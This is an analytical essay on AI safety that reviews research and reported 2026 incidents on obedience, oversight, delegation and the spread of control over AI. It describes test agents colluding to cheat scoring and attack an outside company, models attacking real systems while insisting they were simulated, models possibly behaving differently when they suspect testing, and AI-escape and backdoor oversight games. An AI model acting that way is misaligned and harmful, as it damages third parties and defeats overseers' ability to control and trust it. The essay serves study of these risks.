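Suppose that each of the million copies has a 1 per cent chance of turning against its users. If the copies fail independently, about 990,000 stay sound, and the number hardly ever differs from that by more than 300, so the majority is safe. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that all the copies share a flaw that turns them against their users. The average number of sound copies is still 990,000, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that none of them is sound.

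Using several different models reduces this risk. With ten models of 100,000 copies each, and an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw in each model, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one model fails, but only about a one in 40 million chance that five or more do. However, it is doubtful that the flaws would be independent, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. Even a one in a thousand chance of a flaw shared by all ten models would matter far more than the one in 40 million.

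Testing can establish, within limits, how often a system fails. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand tries, testers need about 3,000 tries without a failure. Barak argues in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that developers should make obedience reliable to "multiple 9's" before using AI where it matters. To show 99.999 per cent reliability with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 tries without a failure. These results apply only to situations like the ones tested, so even a million flawless tries will not reveal a shared flaw that appears only in circumstances no tester thought of.

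### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Some found a way to leave each other messages, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack, mostly to find out how the exercises were scored so that they could disguise their cheating from a check that OpenAI wasn't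 running.

The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. One agent refused because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one.

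This was a correlated failure. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. When one copy found a reason to join, the others tended to find it convincing too.

The agents' generosity to each other is also a problem for Drexler's plan to prevent collusion, which relies on making collusion a losing strategy for a selfish system. Many of these agents weren't selfish. Some deliberately ruined their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, and METR didn't see agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Drexler also recommends using systems with different histories and limiting communication between them, and OpenAI's arrangement had failed on both counts. The incident supports those precautions, but it also suggests that incentives alone won't stop copies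 of one model from colluding.

Several facts make the incident less alarming. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and it never intended to release the research model, which it has since deactivated. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no lies. One investigator's personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. If Barak's comparison with Microsoft is right, a scandal like this should change how companies behave.

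### Reckless models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In every case, the instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the model online.

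| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that it was in a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
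| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' own account. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the surroundings looked more real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to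 recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because in most of the reruns it carried on with the attack.

Anthropic found no hidden goals, no attempt to conceal evidence and no cooperation between copies. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. On this evidence, the failures look more like the partial success Barak describes than the scheming Greenblatt describes. The models were useful and mostly obedient, and they failed in a situation nobody had tested. But the failures also support Greenblatt's doubts about deployment checks, because Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that the models could misbehave this severely.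 Finding no scheming is also only weak evidence that there was none, since a competent schemer would leave few signs of it.

Correctly isolating the tests would have prevented these four incidents, but not a separate one that AISI reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take a series of unauthorised actions.

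Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the models. Its newest system for blocking actions as they happen did so reliably. However, a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. This is a risk for any plan in which AI systems watch each other, because a monitor that accepts another system's explanation can repeat its mistake.

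### Teams of obedient agents

A group of AI systems can behave worse than any one of them would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because treating enough of the sick patients would cost at least $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

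Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the program's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. With the older Opus 4.1, the difference was about 5 points. But on another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's result on one job was therefore a poor guide to its result on another, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

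The main cause in the sepsis job was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis job, but a smaller share in the news job.

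Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis job, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

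Each agent in these teams stayed within a bounded task, as tool-like AI is supposed to, and the harm occurred in the gaps between tasks. Some of the agents at Hugging Face likewise treated reporting the attack as outside their job. So splitting work into small pieces, which makes each system easier to control, can leave nobody responsible for the result. The remedy is easy to apply, but it gives one agent wide authority, so a flaw in that agent matters more. The experiments covered only Claude models and jobs designed to have conflicting goals.

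### Better results and more suspicion of tests

Newer models behave better in tests. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but more alignment training reduced it in a test that the models had not trained on.

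Results improved even more on another test, in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. That is a twelvefold improvement within a few months, and two more like it would reduce the rate to about one in 5,000. Barak hopes for this kind of progress, but one large drop doesn't establish a trend, and the test is weak evidence of how often models break rules in everyday work.

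Obedience is harder to check because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

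If a model behaves better when it detects a test, testing could greatly understate how often it breaks the rules in use. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model never breaks the rules when it classifies a situation as a test, and breaks them half the time otherwise. If it classifies 96 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real situations as tests, it will break the rules in 2 per cent of tests and 45 per cent of real situations.

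Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and it can ignore the thought. Believing that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 did real damage while maintaining that nothing around it was real. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in real use. A suspicious model's test results could therefore be better or worse than its behavior in real use, and testers don't know which.

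Testers could run the same scenario in versions that look more and less like a test. If the violation rate barely changes, the result is easier to trust. Companies can also compare test results with records of real use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. It would be a bad sign if violations kept falling in tests while serious incidents in real use did not.

### Weak overseers and strong systems

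As AI overtakes people, people will need AI systems to help supervise it. The usual plan is to have trusted systems oversee slightly stronger ones, which then become the trusted overseers of the next generation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would work by having language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with misconduct. It measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

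| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden traitor | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4 per cent |

The rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger. A chain of overseers also works only if every step succeeds, so five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

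Engels and colleagues used simple games and models released by early 2025, so their percentages are not forecasts. The role-played escapes may have little to do with real ones, and the debates would work less well if the two debaters cooperated to fool the judge. The differences between the games are more informative than the percentages. In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost no advantage. In the programming game, extra ability helped the opponent more than the guard, though mainly because stronger opponents made fewer coding mistakes, not because they hid things better. Developers can therefore improve their chances by choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer. They can also keep the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees small by training each generation to be only a little stronger than the last, if competition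 allows.

A large obedient majority could help by providing many overseers. If each overseer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a hidden flaw, and their misses are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will notice it. But 20 copies of the same model may do hardly better than one, because they may all miss the same flaws.

An overseer that notices a problem also has to report it. Testers could place one misbehaving agent in a team, give the others an easy way to contact a person, and count how many do. At Hugging Face none did, but those agents had no obvious channel for reporting and no instructions to report. If almost none report even when reporting is easy and part of the job, adding more AI systems to the majority will give people little extra warning.

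## Checking that tools are not turned into autonomous agents

An AI system can work properly and obey every instruction, yet stop being a tool if its users keep giving it broader instructions and checking less of what it does. Users often have good reasons for doing this, when close supervision takes too much time or loses them customers.

### Why agents tend to beat tools

Gwern argues that agents get more done than tools, because they act instead of only advising, and that they learn better, because they can choose what to learn from.

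The first advantage grows as AI improves. If an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a change to a website and a person takes one minute to check it, dropping the check saves only a tenth of the time. Once a newer AI prepares the change in five seconds, the check takes up 92 per cent of the time. It is as useful as before, but dropping it now makes the work 13 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits what a firm can gain by speeding up the others. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where if a person accounts for half the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. Trading firms therefore keep people out of most decisions, and when the software goes wrong, staff may not find the fault before the losses mount.

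Customers also tend to want results rather than advice. People who ask a map app for a route want to get somewhere, and would prefer not to have to drive. Gwern adds that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, changes traffic because drivers follow its routes.

An experiment illustrates the second advantage. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a plastic softens, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 tests, while using each result to choose the next temperature, halving the range every time, takes about ten. For an allowed error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). AlphaGo benefited in a similar way. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that people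 had never reached.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers, and it can do better when action helps. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, but the models that attacked real companies during tests had not learned this.

The argument about learning is weaker than it looks because many of Gwern's "actions" take place inside the program, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute and which training example to use next. A program can do all of this and still hand its answer to a person. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything. Developers can therefore get much intelligence from a system without giving it freedom to act in the world. The economic argument is harder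 to answer because it depends on what customers will pay for. Gwern expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the shift from tools to agents, but not to remove the pressure for it.

### How a security team gives up control

Imagine a company whose security team uses an obedient AI to block suspicious addresses, reset passwords and disconnect infected laptops. The AI takes 1,000 actions a day, and one of them is a serious mistake. A person needs two minutes to check an action, and a careful check catches a serious mistake nine times out of ten.

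| | Approve every action | Check 5 per cent afterwards | Read a daily summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 33 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Minutes to hours | None | None |
| Serious mistakes the team catches | 90 per cent, before they do harm | 4.5 per cent, after the event | Only those the summary reveals |
| What the team can still do | Prevent a mistake | Estimate how often the AI goes wrong, and correct it | Ask questions, or switch the AI off |

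Approving everything takes about five full-time people. After a few months in which they reject almost nothing, their manager notices that an intruder can spread through the network while a request to disconnect one laptop waits in the queue. The team switches to checking a sample, which makes the company safer in one respect because the AI now disconnects the laptop at once. But the team can no longer prevent mistakes, and it will take about 22 days, on average, to find the first serious one. Sampling finds common faults sooner. If the AI began to make ten serious mistakes a day, the team would find one after about two days.

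Moving to summaries saves another hour and a half of staff time but doesn't make the AI any faster. This step also gives up the most control, because the AI now writes the only account of its work that anyone reads. The arrangement may work well for years if the AI reports truthfully, but the team has no independent way to find out if it doesn't.

The move is also hard to reverse. By then the AI may be taking 10,000 actions a day, though nobody ever decided to put it in charge of the network. Checking all those actions would require nearly 50 people, few of whom would have recently chosen such actions themselves. Gwern compares this loss of skill to that of drivers who follow satellite navigation.

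### What people approve without reading

Real reviewers do much worse than nine out of ten. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before it runs commands, unless they choose another setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. To find out how carefully people read them, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

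A separate AI check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the AI check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The testers were not working on their own code, and people with more to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer sessions without interruptions. But neither point is likely to explain all of such a large gap.

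Many users had already stopped approving commands one at a time, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic turned on the AI check by default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Personal agents that send email and buy things bring the same choice to people who don't write code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that agents were still rare outside programming early in the year. Personal agents may be harder to check than coding agents, because an AI check can recognise a command that deletes a database, but a polite email that accepts a bad contract looks like any other email, and nobody can unsend it.

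Experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy but still monitor it. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the same study found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users also judge large decisions more critically than small ones. They rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews other people's code for him.

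So the security team could have approved only the AI's plans and irreversible actions, and left the rest to an automatic check. This would have been better than approving everything or checking at random.

### One engineer and a million lines

The largest experiments in delegation so far are software rewrites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one that took 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year.

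The rewrite added just over a million lines of code. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 35 days, so Sumner could not have reviewed the code in the ordinary way. Instead, at least two other copies of Claude checked each piece for faults without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and the program had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner monitored the work and changed the instructions when it went wrong. For example, two minutes into the main run, the copies began undoing each other's work, and he banned the commands responsible. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

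GitHub also rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the project was unaffordable before AI agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that people reviewed the code, but it arrived in 128 batches over about 14.5 weeks, an average of more than 6,000 lines per batch. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists Shopify, X and Discord among the other companies rewriting large programs.

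In these projects, people gave the AI great freedom over the steps but very little over the goal. Sumner could stop reading every line because he had tests that did not depend on Claude's opinion of its own work. Three engineers at OpenAI directed agents that wrote about a million lines in five months. They had less to compare the work against because the project began with no human-written code (OpenAI, *Harness engineering*). A company has no test suite for its hiring or strategy, so the success of the rewrites is little evidence that handing those over to AI would be safe.

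### When the most autonomous systems spread

A single firm could decide to keep its approvals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that enough firms would. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Natural selection needs three conditions, none of which involves biology:

1. **Variation.** Systems differ from one another, for instance in how often they ask permission.
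2. **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and methods.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of system spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects the selection to work through ordinary business decisions. People check an AI's work carefully at first, then remove the checks after months without an error. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as running a new marketing campaign based on past successes, and later give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to loosen control in this way lose to competitors. Even a small advantage compounds. If unsupervised systems start with 1 per cent of the work, and the ratio of unsupervised to supervised work rises by a quarter every three months, they do half of it after about five years.

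Hendrycks also predicts that the winning systems will be selfish, meaning that they will spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. A system that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes do better. He concludes that building some safe AI systems is not enough, because less scrupulous ones will outcompete them. If he is right, Barak's obedient majority would shrink even if nobody attacked it.

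But selection can also favour obedience. Dog breeders have selected for it for centuries, and Barak expects AI customers to do the same. Hendrycks answers that a system can spread by *appearing* useful, and customers can indeed reward only the obedience they see. Still, his case that competition will make AI autonomous is stronger than his case that it will make AI selfish, because customers want the autonomy and would drop a product that visibly worked against them. He also accepts that the outcome is not fixed. He proposes, among other remedies, limits on what AI may do and institutions that reward cooperation, and he notes that enough international coordination could stop the competition driving this process.

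### Losing control without a rogue AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI having to rebel. It points out that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, and taxes from AI companies can fund the government, the government has less reason to listen to the public.

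When people lose influence in one area, they are more likely to lose it in another. People who no longer earn much have less money to influence politics, and a government that doesn't need them may not protect their incomes. Strict human oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage, so the firms most able to resist the trend are also the most likely to fail. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence as a result.

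This is a serious problem for the case for obedient AI, because both of Barak's conditions could hold throughout. Obedient systems could use nearly all of the world's inference compute, and defenders could stop every attack, while each system obeyed a company or ministry that needed people less and less.

In a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined several scenarios in which people gradually turn most of the economy over to millions of AI assistants. He wrote the post after talking to people involved in a forecast of fast but continuous AI progress.

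- In the best case, the assistants really do want to follow orders. Before events move beyond human understanding, people ask them for a way to keep the world safe, and it works, although nobody quite knows how.
- In a second case, the assistants are only mostly aligned, but they have such varied aims that they find it useful to keep laws and markets. People survive as a poor minority with legal rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped with the scenarios, gave something like this about a 5 per cent chance of working.
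- In a third, AI systems agree among themselves that they no longer need to include people. Alexander suggests that all copies of one company's model might act as a single faction, which would leave human beings, with their billions of competing aims, at a disadvantage.

Alexander compares the handover to European colonisation. A local leader who was losing a war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the leader's rival then had to make a deal with the French. Everybody could see where this was leading but could not coordinate to stop it. He thinks the United States and China might adopt AI in the same way, each to keep up with the other.

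The best and worst cases look much alike until late in the process. In both, the economy grows, the assistants are helpful and people feel in control. Even in the best case, the AI is no longer tool-like, because people depend on a protection they don't understand. People would have to check the assistants' obedience before the handover, because afterwards they could do little about a bad result.

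These stories may portray people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the kinds of feedback that make matters worse. In his view, societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, so he expects major conflict over AI and possibly sudden reversals. He borrows the historian Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Strikes and elections could slow the handover. But conflict could also speed it up, since a government that fears unrest at home or a rival abroad has more reason to automate its police and army. So even if Jedlička is right to doubt a smooth handover, that doesn't make a good outcome more likely.

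### Autonomy as an optional product

Drexler replies that people choose to build autonomy and that it doesn't come with intelligence. In his view, an autonomous agent is one product that AI services could make, and even the work of improving AI divides into bounded tasks that need no long-term aims.

The Bun rewrite fits this view quite well. The 64 copies of Claude worked very fast on small pieces, while Sumner kept charge of the larger purpose. Drexler is right that autonomy is optional for any one buyer, but that doesn't answer Hendrycks's argument about what happens to buyers who decline it. Declining is a more secure option where the law or an insurer imposes the same limits on every competitor, because a firm then loses nothing by keeping its approval steps.

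### A predictor without goals

Bengio proposes "Scientist AI" as a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without agency, and to make agents safer where people build them anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a world model that would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that would use those theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities, so the system could report its uncertainty instead of committing to a single theory. It would not be rewarded for changing the world.

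The design has several protections against hidden goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. Users can also guard against self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways voters, by asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence. This removes any advantage in choosing an answer for its effects. Bengio and his co-authors also argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because the training problem has a single best solution and extra computation brings the system closer to it.

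As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit set by people. The limit has to be very low, since even rare failures add up over a million actions a day. The guardrail must also assess whole plans, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that are harmless individually.

The 2025 paper is a research plan, not a description of a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to pursue it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposed a related design in 2026. Ordinary guardrails are already in wide use. Claude Code's AI check sits between an agent and its actions, as Bengio proposes, but it is a conventional model without his safeguards against hidden goals. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial examples,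 the check missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. The examples were harder than normal use, but a rogue AI would look for such cases.

An agent that must wait for approval from a Scientist AI guardrail can't outrun it, however fast the agent is. But a rogue system on a stolen server would not be subject to that check. The Scientist AI could predict the rogue system's next moves and recommend a response, but a person or another AI would have to carry it out. If a person takes two minutes to approve each step, a defence that could act every 10 seconds slows to one action every 130 seconds. With a defensive agent and a guardrail that answers in two seconds, it acts every 12 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show why a goal-free predictor would probably need agents to work for it in an emergency. It can make those agents safer and give people a second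 opinion from a system with no stake in the result, but it does not remove the need for autonomous defenders.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

A high approval rate proves little by itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. The following signs are more informative:

- Reviewers approve dangerous requests that testers have planted. This is the most direct test, and an organisation can repeat it every month without risk if approval of a planted request has no real effect.
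- Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the request, or refusals become rarer as the day goes on.
- Users create standing permissions that cover almost anything. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had done so.
- The reviewer's only information comes from the system under review.
- A refusal changes nothing, because the system reaches the same result by another route or asks someone else.
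- Reviewers can't explain, without asking the AI, why they approved a recent decision.
- Nobody dares to refuse, because the organisation can no longer work without the system. Managers can find this out by switching it off for a day, with warning, and seeing what stops.

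## Asking whose orders the systems follow

Even if AI systems stay obedient and people keep checking their work, the outcome depends on what those people want. Barak's condition that most AI obeys responsible people could fail in two opposite ways. Control of powerful systems could be spread among thousands of people, some of whom would want to do harm, or held by a handful whom nobody else may be able to stop.

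### How obedient AI could lead to disaster

Herd has doubts about training obedience, but in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) he considers what would happen if developers succeeded. His argument has five steps.

1. The first human-level systems follow orders. The people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everybody else's, and obedience is probably easier to build than good values.
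2. Nobody uses these systems to stop others from building their own, a step that researchers call a "pivotal act". If AI improves over years instead of days, an early system would have to hack into rival projects and then watch the world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try.
3. Powerful systems therefore spread to more and more owners, and eventually the systems can improve themselves without human help.
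4. Any owner can then order a system to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself more intelligent and invent new weapons.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, so every owner has a reason to move before the others. Sooner or later, somebody does.

Herd compares the last step to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, even though both would be better off cooperating. This version has a growing number of players and is played only once. It could end in extinction or a permanent dictatorship even if every AI obeys its owner.

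The more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will order a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so. With nine owners, the number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.9 per cent a year. With 1,000 owners, it is about 63 per cent.

### Objections to Herd's argument

One reader noticed that two of the steps conflict. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act must be possible, because a winning attack would stop all rivals. Herd replied that such an act could be possible but very bloody, so decent people would put it off and somebody more ruthless would act first. He came to see this as the biggest problem with a world of many owners.

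Others doubted that anyone could hide such a project, because an early system would need either a large cluster of chips to improve itself or factories with a precision that people find extremely hard to achieve. Herd said he meant a later stage, when robots can do the factory work, which he expected within ten years. Another reader pointed out that defenders can build self-expanding factories too. Herd answered that responsible owners would be slower to turn the moon over to military production, let alone the Earth, but he conceded that the balance between attack and defence is unknown. These objections have some merit, since a project that starts with a thousandth of the world's computing power would have to stay hidden while it doubled about ten times relative to everyone else to catch up.

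A more hopeful reader thought that more players might make the world safer, because everyone who wants to survive is a natural ally against an attacker. Herd accepted that this might be true of nuclear weapons, but thought an AI attack could be too subtle to provoke retaliation. He also thought that an owner whose AI can make everything has little need for allies or trade.

A well-designed obedient system would also warn its owner if an order was likely to end in disaster, and it would recommend cooperation if that served the owner better. Herd agreed, but he wasn't sure that cooperation would serve every owner better. He thought a proposal to share the gains from AI widely might reduce the temptation to strike first, at least among a few governments, but he was less hopeful about its effect on teenagers with a grudge.

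After the discussion, Herd decided that humanity could survive with a handful of superhuman systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He also reversed the second step, and now expected the first groups with such systems to attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. He hoped they would declare a moratorium on further development, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build AI with good values, and hand control to that AI before a tyrant took power. So even in Herd's best case, obedient AI is a temporary measure that works only if a very small group uses enormous power well.

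### Dangerous knowledge

The disaster Herd describes begins with a race between owners. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks the knowledge superhuman AI would produce is dangerous even without such a race. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some cheap, simple technology could destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but AI that speeds up science might find in a few years what would otherwise have taken centuries.

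Some people would use obedient AI to kill on a massive scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked.

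Developers can train AI to refuse such people, but Nielsen considers this protection unstable. Researchers all study the same laws of nature, but people disagree about which questions an AI should refuse, and armies, companies and open-source groups will set different limits. Refusals are also cheap to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model, which then gave far more help with dangerous biology.

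Nielsen goes further, arguing that much alignment work makes matters worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success drew money and talent into the race for superhuman AI. He thinks people confuse controlling such AI with being safe from it.

Two replies in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *ASI existential risk* deserve weight. One is that biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology, may be the only fields in which a recipe for ruin is plausible. If so, defenders have fewer fields to work on, though biology is also where they are weakest. The other is that better defences are only temporary, while an aligned superhuman AI could provide lasting protection. But it would have to stop everyone else from building or using dangerous technology, which again requires somebody to have enormous power.

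Nielsen prefers to make the world harder to damage. In *Which Future?* (2026), he points out that nobody prevents fires by trying to make matches safe. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials and fire detection. Nielsen gives defenders good advice, but it is no reason to neglect obedience, since he agrees that rogue AI would be dangerous too.

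### How quickly powerful models spread

Open-weight models are the clearest evidence on how fast control of AI systems spreads, because anyone can download and alter them. In 2025, AISI found that they trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months. If the gap is still that size, an open-weight model able to take over AISI's hardest test network would appear between about June and October 2027.

Developers can try to make an open model less dangerous by leaving material out of its training data. This makes misuse harder mainly for people who lack the skill to retrain the model. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left out certain viruses. The model did very badly on those viruses, but its developers warned that further training might undo the protection. Because they released the model and its training code, Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that others could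 undo it quickly.

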